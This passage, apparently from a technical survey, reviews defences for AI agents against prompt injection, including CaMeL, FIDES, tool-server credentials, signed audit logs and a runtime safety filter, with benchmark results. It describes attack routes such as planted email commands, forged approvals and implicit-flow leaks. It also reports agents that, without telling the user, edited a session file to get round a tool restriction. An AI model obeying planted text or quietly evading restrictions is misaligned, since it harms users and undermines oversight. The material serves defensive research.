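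Rules about tool calls can still stop many attacks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites results for Progent, a system that enforces such rules, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted commands. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

### Labels that follow the data

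Checking an address's form does not show where the address came from. With *information-flow control*, the software tracks this by labeling each piece of data with its origin and passing the label on to everything derived from it.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known system of this kind for language models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after seeing "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years. According to TechSpot, CaMeL splits the work between two models when a user makes a request, such as sending the meeting notes to the address in Bob's last email.

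1. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch Bob's last email, find the address in it, and send the notes there.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The interpreter gives the address the email's label.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter consults a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as small functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments, then allow or deny it. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

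An instruction hidden in the email can't change the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email. The attacker can still supply a false address, which the label is meant to catch.

In this design, the privileged model writes its program before any tool runs, so it needs advance information about the format of each tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that two benchmarks lacked this information and that the researchers had to add it to every tool description, which they consider a modest, one-time job.

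*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time. The conversation with the model has its own label, which starts as trusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model summarise it into a new variable. It can also open the variable, but the whole conversation is then labelled untrusted.

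A sensitive tool call $f$ with $n$ arguments may go ahead only if

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \text{trusted}$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label of the conversation in which the model chose the call, and $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels of the arguments. The symbol $\sqcup$ combines labels, and one untrusted label makes the result untrusted. The operator can relax the rule for individual arguments. For example, an email's text may come from an untrusted web page as long as the recipient doesn't.

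FIDES also has secrecy labels, which record who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A policy that checks these labels stops the agent from sending the summary to anyone else, even if an attacker has misled the agent.

### Security and lost utility

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. After they excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged, planted commands succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without an attack.

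| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The researchers report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent subject to the same checks. However, an agent without those checks completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four environments, while FIDES completed 50%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble handling variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

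The zero also depends on labels that the researchers based on the benchmark's attacks, marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The test of AIOpsShield had a similar weakness, because the defence used the attacker's own tool to find writable fields. A real operator has to label the fields without a list of the attacks.

In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a large payment suspicious by its amount, without opening the untrusted description, and changed the password. Amounts were labeled as trusted, even though the payer chooses them.

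*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that FIDES's policy also works in another system, FORGE. The policy, combined with a defence that repeats the user's request after every batch of tool results, kept the attack success rate on AgentDojo below 1%.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. The paper also describes a gap in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program changes the variable, but a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. For example, it could leave a marker at "yes" only if an account balance is high. The marker then reveals whether the balance is high but carries no secrecy label, so CaMeL allows an email that depends on it. An outsider would find it hard to make CaMeL run such a program, because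 the model that writes the program doesn't read the outsider's text.

Garby and colleagues built a language for agents in which every operation passes labels on, and gave a computer-checked proof that it does. An agent written in it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks. A proof like theirs covers only what happens after the software assigns the labels. *Agenra* (2026), which proves that confidential data can't leave a system unless a trusted step releases it, explicitly assumes that the labels at the source are correct.

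### Tasks that depend on untrusted content

Many of FIDES's failures on banking tasks were the intended result of its policy. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so the software blocked the payment. Costa and colleagues call such tasks *data-dependent*. By their count, these make up 5% of the office tasks but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks.

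*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that such tasks are impossible if the planning model never receives untrusted content. The system needs a way to pass selected information to that model. FIDES can do this by having the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in his inbox, the planning model is told only whether there is a request. Costa and colleagues reason that a yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected command, so a policy could accept it. They left this feature out of their evaluation because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

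Even a yes-or-no answer can convey a false fact, however. If the question is whether the department head has approved a refund, a forged email produces the answer "yes" and the agent pays. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies labels to browser agents, treats such attacks as *data injection*, in which the attacker supplies data that the task relies on. It requires a person to approve any consequential action that depends on untrusted data.

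The security pipeline has the same problem because it must take the address it blocks from a log. Labels could at least distinguish the address the server recorded for a connection from one that appears only in the text of a request. A rule that blocked only recorded addresses would prevent an attacker from getting the payment provider blocked by naming its address in a forged message. The rule wouldn't help if the attacker had broken into one of the provider's machines and attacked from there.

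### Authorisation in the tool server

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls everything the model reads, and therefore every tool call it makes. The paper puts the protection in the tool server, the software that carries out those calls.

Researchers studied a service that manages bookings for many hotels. A manager may have access to three hotels but be working on only one. A conventional tool for listing bookings takes a hotel number from the model, and the server checks that the manager has access to that hotel. A misled model can supply the number of either of the other two hotels, and the check still passes. The researchers call such a model a *stochastic deputy*, after the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf.

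The researchers' alternative tool has no field for the hotel. The server reads the permitted hotels from a signed credential that the model can't alter. To test the change, they gave agents a plausible request to compare the current hotel with another.

| Tool | Trials | Trials that returned the other hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel number, checked against the manager's access | 41 | 26 |
| The same, plus an instruction never to fetch another hotel | 33 | 0 |
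| No hotel number | 56 | 12 |

With the hotel number in place, the server granted every attempt, and the other 15 agents didn't try. The instruction worked in all 33 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, and a different model might ignore the instruction.

When the tool had no hotel number option, all 12 failures happened outside the tool. The test system kept the current hotel in an ordinary file, and the agents used a command line to change that file or write a new one. No attacker told them to do this, and none of them mentioned it to the user. The real service uses a signed credential instead, and its server refused every altered credential the researchers sent. Removing an option from a tool therefore helps only if the agent can't restore it another way.

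The formal goal is weaker than the test. For a person $p$ with access to the hotels $E(p)$, it requires that any sequence of tool calls $\sigma$, however hostile, satisfy

$$\text{Rows}(\sigma) \subseteq \bigcup_{t \in E(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

In other words, the server returns only rows about hotels that $p$ can access. The 26 leaks in the first row of the table meet this condition because the manager had access to the other hotel. Preventing them requires a credential that covers only the hotel in use. The goal also applies only to reading. It doesn't protect against a false guest note in the right hotel, or against a misled agent that cancels a booking there.

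The security pipeline could apply the same idea by giving its tool for blocking traffic no field for choosing a machine. The software would then always act on the machine that raised the alert. Planted text couldn't redirect the action to another machine, but the agent also couldn't block traffic on a second machine if the intruder moved there.

### What a signed log proves

The hotel experiment also produced a misleading audit log, although nobody had altered it. Some agents used the session file of a neighbouring trial, so the server recorded their actions under that trial's name. As a result, an agent that had resisted an attack appeared to have obeyed it.

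A signature would not have corrected them. In a signed, append-only log, as in Shah and Kathrotia's audit records, the fingerprint of each new record $m_i$ also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

Nobody can feasibly find two inputs for which $H$ gives the same output, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. The software signs the latest fingerprint with a secret key. If an intruder later edits the third record, its fingerprint and all later ones change, so the last one no longer matches the signed value. Somebody outside the machine should keep a copy of that value, because an intruder who has stolen the key could otherwise recompute and sign the whole log, or cut off its end.

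The signature proves that the log contained this text when the software signed it and that nobody has changed it since. An intruder therefore can't secretly erase evidence of the intrusion or insert a forged approval into last week's records. But the signature doesn't show that the software recorded every event, or that a visitor's claim in the log is true.

Signed credentials have the same limit. Baig and colleagues check the form of each permission but not whether the administrator should have granted it. They write that a mistaken grant yields "a correct system serving a wrong policy".

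### A safety certificate and the state it reads

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) proposes a filter between a model and its tools, with a mathematical guarantee that the probability of irreversible harm during a task stays below a chosen limit, whichever model is used. The filter assumes the worst about anything that logs of past runs do not establish, and it always allows the agent to stop and hand over to a person.

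The filter doesn't judge the whole transcript $h_t$ of prompts, tool calls and replies. A function $\varphi$ reduces the transcript to a state $s_t = \varphi(h_t)$ made up of a few yes-or-no facts. In the researchers' file-system test, the facts were whether the agent was in a protected directory, could write files, had confirmation, and had already issued a destructive command. For each state $s$, the filter has a list $D(s)$ of permitted actions. The highest probability of harm within $k$ more steps is

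$$\bar{V}_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar{V}_{k-1}(s')$$

The value is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once the agent has stopped. With no steps left, it is 0 in every harmless state. $q(s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $C_{s,a}$ contains every set of probabilities that the logs don't rule out. The formula therefore assumes that the model makes the worst choices it could and that the probabilities are the worst that the logs allow. The researchers remove actions from the lists until the value for the whole task is within the limit.

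For example, suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the logs show 4,000 uses without harm. If the operator wants 95% confidence across 100 combinations of state and action, the filter's upper bound on the chance of harm is still 3.2% per use. If the logs contain too few uses, the bound is 100%.

In the file-system test, none of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended in harm. The researchers ran a scripted agent and six configurations of small Qwen2.5 models 150 times each. In about a quarter of the runs, the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, this attack succeeded in 31 of 39 runs against the 7-billion-parameter model at its most predictable setting. That model completed 55.3% of its tasks both with and without the filter.

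The guarantee's four stated assumptions are that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, harm is permanent, stopping is always possible and safe, and the environment responds in the same way to every model. The operator also has to know every possible outcome of each action. None of these conditions covers an attacker who falsifies the state, yet the filter computes the state from a transcript that may contain the attacker's text.

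In the test, the agent could obtain confirmation by reading a file. If a real system recognised confirmation by looking for an approval in the file's text, an attacker who planted a false approval would change the state to "confirmed", and the filter would permit a write to the protected directory. The calculation would be correct for the confirmed state, but the agent would not really be in that state. The 1,050 runs did not test forged states, because the planted instruction tried to change the agent's actions and not the facts that determine its state.

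Baheri and Wei allow for some error in the first assumption. If the history can shift an action's outcome probabilities by a total of $\eta$, the bound on harm over $T$ steps rises by at most $T\eta/2$. With ten steps and $\eta = 0.02$, that adds up to 10 percentage points. An attacker who can forge confirmation at will could cause a far larger shift, making the bound useless.

The filter can itself record some facts, such as which commands it has let through, and get the current directory from the operating system. It could consult an approval database for confirmation. When the only evidence is text that an attacker could have written, the indistinguishability theorem applies to this filter as to any other rule.

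Assuming that stopping is safe is reasonable when the agent is only writing a file, but not during an intrusion. An attacker might also be able to cause the stop. The filter ends a run after four forbidden proposals in a row, so planted text that kept a model proposing to delete the logs would be enough.
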